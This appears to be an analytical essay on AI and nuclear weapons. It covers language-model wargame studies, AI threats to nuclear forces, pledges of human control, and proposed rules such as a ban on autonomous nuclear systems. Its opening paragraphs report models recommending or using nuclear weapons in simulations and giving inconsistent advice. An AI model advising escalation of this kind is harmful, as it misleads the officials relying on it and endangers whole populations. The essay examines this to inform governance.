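So a model that almost never recommends nuclear use in a single answer could still use nuclear weapons in almost half of such games. The rest of the gap probably comes from the rules, how the models reacted to each other, and the different model versions.

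Models' advice is also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues got the same answer in all five runs for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, so an official who consulted such a model could get different advice by asking again. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne said that no one is giving chatbots control of missile silos, but that chatbots already advise human strategists. The simulations are useful warnings about that advisory role because they show that some models will recommend nuclear use and that a deadline can change their behaviour. However, they can't establish how often this would happen in a real crisis, or whether leaders would follow the advice.

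### Conventional threats to nuclear forces

The second route to nuclear use is a conventional counterforce attack. AI can help locate mobile launchers and submarines, and help conventional weapons reach them. A state that fears losing its ability to retaliate may be tempted to use its nuclear weapons first in a crisis. In peacetime, it may build more of them, adopt launch on warning or widen the conditions for nuclear use. The state with the better conventional weapons may also become more willing to attack its rival's nuclear forces.

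Like SIPRI, Sethi warns in *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability* that better intelligence and targeting could threaten second-strike forces and lead states to adopt riskier postures. Sethi works at a defence think tank in New Delhi, so the view also has support in India, whose smaller nuclear force would be among the more exposed.

Ukraine has shown that even a state without nuclear weapons can damage nuclear forces. According to Su and colleagues, Ukrainian drones with AI-assisted navigation and target recognition hit Russian strategic bombers, early-warning aircraft and early-warning radar sites in 2024 and 2025. The *Kyiv Post* reported that Ukraine trained the AI at an aviation museum for its "Spiderweb" attack on Russian airfields.

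In November 2024, Russia revised its nuclear doctrine to put more emphasis on aerospace attacks, explicitly including drones, as a possible reason for nuclear use. Chernavskikh and Palayer connect this to the drone war, but the attacks on bomber bases that they cite took place in March and June 2025, too late to have caused the revision. Russia didn't respond to any of the strikes with nuclear weapons, perhaps partly because its missiles in silos and on submarines could still retaliate. So losing part of a nuclear force does not automatically lead to nuclear use, but a state with fewer weapons in reserve might react differently.

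Chernavskikh and Palayer accept that large and varied arsenals are likely to remain relatively secure. They cite a 2025 article in which Charles Glaser judges that key parts of advanced states' second-strike forces should survive in the near term. They are more worried about India, North Korea and Pakistan, which have smaller and less varied forces.

A calculation with invented figures shows why the size of a force matters. Suppose that an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying any given launcher, and that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. The chance of destroying all of 20 launchers would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. With 200 launchers, it would be less than one in 25,000, and about ten would survive on average. Even a very effective attack would therefore probably leave the larger force able to retaliate. Having more launchers would help much less if the attempts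 were not independent, for example if one cyberattack could cut the command links to every launcher.

Governments may respond to the threat before it is real. Su and colleagues describe a 2024 report from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons, that argued for road-mobile missiles because AI and better sensors could make US submarines easier to find. Chernavskikh and Palayer think fear of advanced US conventional weapons is probably one reason for China's nuclear build-up. AI could therefore contribute to an arms race even if submarines and mobile launchers stay hard to destroy.

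A broader objection is that past experience makes AI unlikely to undermine nuclear deterrence, as R. Sharma argues in a 2025 article that Su and colleagues cite. Deterrence has outlasted earlier advances such as spy satellites and highly accurate missiles. But a technology can leave deterrence in place and still make a catastrophic mistake more likely, such as the one the false alarm of 1983 could have caused. Payne raises the possibility of "survivorship bias", since every crisis between nuclear-armed great powers so far has ended without nuclear use. That record does not show how close any of those crises came to nuclear use.

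## Human control and the proposed rules for AI in nuclear forces

A promise to keep humans in charge of the decision to launch a nuclear strike would leave much of the danger in place. A president could still order a strike because software had misread a conventional attack.

Su, Chernavskikh and Wan found in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (March 2025) that states' commitments on AI in nuclear forces centred on keeping a "human in the loop". In October, Su and colleagues examined what governments mean by such phrases and what rules could follow from them. Together, SIPRI's two publications on governance argue that states agree on human control but not on what it requires, so rules have to cover more than the final decision.

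### What governments have promised

France, the United Kingdom and the United States made the first commitment in July 2022, in a working paper for a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 treaty that recognizes them, China and Russia as nuclear weapon states. They promised human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". They also promised procedures that would give leaders enough time to gather information in a crisis.

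In February 2023, the United States included the same promise in a draft declaration on the responsible military use of AI, but removed it before the declaration's launch in November. According to the March paper, consultations with allies had suggested that the subject needed "much more discussion". The October report explains more specifically that officials of non-nuclear-armed states had questioned the principle itself. By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration.

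The sentence appeared again in the Blueprint for Action, the outcome of the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in September 2024. The March paper's main text misdates this summit to November. More than 60 countries endorsed the non-binding document, including four with nuclear weapons. China attended but did not endorse it. But in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly stressed the need for human control "over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

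The table shows the position of each nuclear-armed state as the two SIPRI publications describe it.

| State | Public position on human control | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| France, United Kingdom, United States | 2022 working paper and 2024 Blueprint | Actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions |
| Pakistan | 2024 Blueprint | The same |
| China | 2024 statement with the United States | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
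| Russia | No clear official stance, though a senior commander has opposed replacing humans for now | – |
| India | No clear official stance, though retired military analysts favour human oversight | – |
| Israel, North Korea | No clear official stance | – |

Su and colleagues nevertheless write that all five NPT nuclear weapon states have broadly accepted human control as an implicit norm. The evidence for Russia is thin. Sergei Karakaev, commander of its Strategic Rocket Forces, said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", because the technology had not been fully studied. That judgement could change as AI improves. Russia was also reportedly reluctant to negotiate a shared commitment when the United States proposed one to the five states.

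### Which steps need a human

Biden and Xi's promise covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2022 text also covers actions critical to "informing" that decision, but it doesn't list them.

Suppose that software classifies a missile launch as an attack, selects targets for retaliation and presents three options to a president, who picks one. This would satisfy the Biden–Xi wording. Whether it satisfied the 2022 wording would depend on what people could do at each step:

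- At the warning stage, an officer might see only the words "attack, high confidence", or might also see the sensor readings and have time to check them. Only the second officer could do much more than repeat the software's conclusion.
- In targeting, planners might choose the targets themselves or approve a list too long to examine.
- If the software dropped the option of waiting before the president saw the list, a human would have made the choice, but from a range that a machine had narrowed.
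- A person would give the final order, but software might authenticate it and send it to the crews.

Automation bias could weaken human control at each of these steps, and countries also differ in who may authorize nuclear use. The SIPRI researchers don't specify what the limits should be. They want nuclear-armed states to name the systems and actions that worry them most and agree on limits for those.

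Governments have a more detailed vocabulary for human control of conventional weapons, because they have debated autonomous weapons at the United Nations (UN) since 2014. A 2024 UN report listed what states think operators need: enough information about the weapon and its surroundings, and the ability to limit its targets, area and duration, change its mission, and interrupt or deactivate it. Nuclear forces could not meet every item on this list. No one can recall a ballistic missile, for instance, so people would have to exercise all their control before launch.

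Even in that debate, states disagree about how much control is enough. Russia considers it inappropriate to discuss "forms and degrees of human involvement", and the United Kingdom says involvement will vary with the weapon and the circumstances.

The United States prefers the term "human judgement" for conventional weapons. A 2023 Department of Defense directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Supporters of this wording argue that "human in the loop" misleadingly suggests that someone guides a weapon all the way to impact. For example, an operator who fires a homing missile at a ship uses judgement in choosing the target, but nobody controls the missile's final approach.

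The US standard is stricter for nuclear weapons. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. In the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025, Congress also made it US policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for human action in carrying out such decisions. The act's policy protects human control over carrying out a decision more clearly than human control over the analysis a president sees beforehand.

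Su and colleagues call human judgement a "lower bar" than human control. Human judgement would be the standard for an AI-guided conventional missile, even one aimed at a radar that also served an enemy's nuclear forces.

### Objections to the principle

In closed meetings, some officials of non-nuclear-armed states have objected that a promise of human control could make nuclear use by humans look legitimate. This objection helps explain why the sentence disappeared from the 2023 declaration. A related complaint is that talk of reducing nuclear risks makes possessing nuclear weapons seem normal and distracts from disarmament.

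SIPRI's researchers report these concerns but don't rebut them. The March paper recommends building confidence outside traditional disarmament forums and without the label "nuclear risk reduction". That might bring more states into the talks, but it would not change what the principle implies. Adding a sentence that says human control does not make nuclear use lawful or acceptable would address the concerns more directly. Nuclear-armed states might refuse to sign a text that includes it, since their deterrence depends on the threat of use.

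Critics also object that the principle achieves too little. Su and colleagues quote a 2024 essay in which Saltini and Pan wrote that such commitments offer "little more than an illusion of safety" without benchmarks and governance frameworks. Saltini added in 2025 that even if all five NPT nuclear weapon states declared that humans would have the final say, there would be no simple way to verify their declarations.

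The SIPRI researchers largely agree with the critics here. In the March paper, they propose a two-tier approach in which all nuclear-armed states would first commit to human control and then add limits for particular systems. They want the limits to be adaptable because AI changes quickly and one model can serve many purposes. In 2024, for example, China's military adapted a public language model from the US company Meta for intelligence analysis. A limit based on a model's technical characteristics could soon be out of date, and a rule written for command systems might not suit early warning.

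### What the proposals would change

The least demanding proposals would help governments understand the risks. Nuclear-armed states could identify which attributes of AI they find destabilizing and how each might cause problems in warning, targeting or communications. A UN study could collect their views. States could also add AI to fail-safe reviews, in which a government looks for ways its own nuclear forces could fail. The United States conducted such a review in 2022. A state can conduct one alone and in secret. A shared list of destabilizing attributes would be harder to produce, because a government that named the AI systems it feared most would reveal where it felt vulnerable.

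Testing standards would change what software must achieve before a military can use it. Su and colleagues suggest stricter requirements for riskier systems, modelled on the European Union's AI Act, which covers civilian uses. Like-minded states could also agree on methods for red teaming, or simulating attacks on a system to find its weaknesses. Standards for early-warning systems would have to limit false alarms, not just require high overall accuracy.

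The paper also suggests a shutdown mechanism for AI in nuclear forces, citing a commitment that technology companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Such a mechanism would suit software that recommends or carries out actions, but it could be dangerous in early warning, because switching off a faulty system during a crisis might leave leaders without information they need.

Rules of conduct would limit what armed forces do rather than what they own. Two US-Soviet agreements serve as models, a 1972 agreement on incidents at sea and a 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities. The 1989 agreement is the closer model because it also covered interference with the other side's command and control networks. A modern version could ban AI-assisted cyberattacks on nuclear command systems or require uncrewed submarines to stay away from submarines that carry nuclear missiles.

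Such rules would work less well against surveillance. Su and colleagues give the example of Australian, British and US work on using AI to analyse sonar data and track Chinese submarines. China could see a ship that came too close, but not what software the three navies used on their recordings. The March paper proposes a norm against poisoning the data that safety-critical systems depend on. This would at least address a hostile act, though the victims might still struggle to detect the tampering or prove who did it.

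Hotlines and national declarations would change what states tell each other. The first Moscow–Washington hotline dates from 1963, and the two governments agreed on another link for cyber incidents in 2013. Su and colleagues think a similar link for AI could be particularly relevant to India and Pakistan. It could help after a drone strays across the border, but it would have been too slow for India to tell Pakistan what warhead a BrahMos missile carried, unless India had called before firing.

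Governments would issue national declarations describing their plans for AI in nuclear forces and promising to use it responsibly. The UN Security Council could then endorse these promises. Other states could compare the declarations with later behaviour, but a government could publish a reassuring declaration that omits its most worrying programme.

### A ban on autonomous nuclear weapons

The most concrete proposal is an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. Su and colleagues present it as easily achievable in the near term because no state is thought to operate such a system yet. In 2023, members of the US Congress proposed a national version, a bill to bar the use of government funds to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system.

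The October report does not define "autonomous", and the drawbacks of a ban would depend heavily on the definition. The table compares three possible versions. The assessments are the writer's own.

| What the ban would cover | What states would give up | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Launching nuclear weapons without a human order | The option of automatic retaliation | Almost nothing, because the difference is in software and procedures |
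| Nuclear-armed uncrewed vehicles that navigate by themselves for long periods | Poseidon, in Russia's case, and similar future weapons | Some vehicles, submarines and bases |
| Autonomous platforms able to carry either nuclear or conventional weapons | Some conventional drones and uncrewed aircraft as well | The platforms, but not easily their software or what they were built to carry |

The first version would require little change from most governments, since they already say or imply that humans will decide. The exception might be a state that feared losing its leaders in a first strike and wanted a system that could retaliate without them.

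Su and colleagues think the third version, which extends the ban to dual-capable platforms, might be necessary. Otherwise, a state could build an uncrewed bomber, call it conventional and fit it with nuclear weapons in a crisis. But this extension would weaken the claim that the ban is easy to achieve, because states would have to give up conventional systems they value to prevent a nuclear use they might never have planned. The ban would also need careful wording. Dual-capable missiles such as Russia's Iskander already steer themselves after launch, so a ban on every dual-capable weapon that does this would cover much of the world's existing missile force.

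Any version of these rules would be difficult to verify. The March paper points out that AI does not necessarily alter a weapon's physical signature, and that the access inspectors would need is "practically impossible, even in cooperative regimes". Even if inspectors could examine the software, its owner could change it after they left. They would have a better chance of checking visible features, such as whether an aircraft has a cockpit. States have some experience of dealing with secrecy in verification. Since 2014, the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification has brought nuclear-armed and non-nuclear-armed states together to study how to verify disarmament.

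A ban on vehicles could affect Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater vehicle that Russia designed to carry a nuclear weapon to coastal targets in the United States. *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (Nilsen, 2026) describes it as a second-strike weapon, 24 metres long, with a reported range of 10,000 kilometres. Nothing in this description implies that Poseidon could launch itself, so a ban on launches without a human order would not affect it.

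After launch, Poseidon would take about four days to cover its full range at an assumed speed of 100 kilometres an hour. If the war ended on the second day, Russia would need a way to stop it, but radio signals travel poorly through seawater. The ability to interrupt the weapon would be the hardest item to guarantee on the UN's list of what operators need.

Russia has made progress with the Poseidon programme since Su and colleagues wrote of its "alleged development". In late October 2025, President Vladimir Putin claimed that a submarine had launched a Poseidon and that the weapon's nuclear power plant had run for a time. The *Khabarovsk*, the first of three submarines designed to carry the Poseidon, first put to sea on 17 August 2026, according to Russian military blogs that Nilsen cites. It can reportedly carry six of the weapons. The submarine was still on trials, and Russia was still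 building a Poseidon base in the Pacific.

A ban would therefore be easier for Russia to accept now than after Poseidon enters service, but Russia has already spent at least a decade developing the weapon. The other nuclear-armed states would be asking Russia to give up a nearly finished weapon while they gave up only future options. Russia would probably want something in return, such as limits on US missile defences, and the negotiation would then no longer be mainly about AI.

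### Where states could negotiate

In March 2025, the SIPRI authors wrote that a standalone platform for AI and nuclear weapons "could be a valuable step forwards". By October, with Saalman as an additional author, they considered a dedicated forum unrealistic because nuclear-armed states distrusted each other and differed too much in their use of military AI.

Every existing forum has gaps. The NPT does not include India, Israel, North Korea or Pakistan, and its members have not reached consensus at a review conference since 2010, according to the March paper. Talks among the five nuclear weapon states have stalled since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The UN debate on autonomous weapons covers only conventional arms.

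The October report therefore favours REAIM and Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament (CEND), an informal initiative launched by the United States. Officials from more than 40 states take part in CEND, including some from nuclear-armed states outside the NPT. Neither forum can impose rules, but both let governments discuss how a crisis might escalate without first settling their disputes over disarmament. The hope is that these discussions will lead to talks among the five or to a UN working group.

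### The proposals and the diplomacy of 2026

At REAIM's third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration, including France and the United Kingdom. The United States and China did not endorse it. The United States had endorsed the 2024 Blueprint, so REAIM, the forum that the SIPRI authors favoured, had lost the support of its most powerful participant.

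The NPT Review Conference was also due in 2026. The Stockholm Initiative, a group of non-nuclear-armed states, had submitted a working paper to the conference warning of design flaws, biased data and the misuse of AI. The conference's decisions could not bind the four nuclear-armed states outside the treaty.

After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the US government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. The channel resembles the hotline that Su and colleagues had proposed. China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) listed a plan to build a "relationship of strategic stability". The phrase seems to describe relations in general rather than strategic stability in the nuclear sense.

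Xi and President Donald Trump met again in Shenzhen in November. Reuters (2026), in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, quoted US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI. Bessent also said, more narrowly, that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Voice of America reported that the agreement was not in any written statement released after the talks. China said in its own account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

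This goes further than the Biden–Xi statement in covering conventional operations that could lead to nuclear use. But the US account requires only that a human be "involved", while the Chinese one requires "control". An officer who approved a list of targets without time to check it would be involved in the decision, but might have little control over it.
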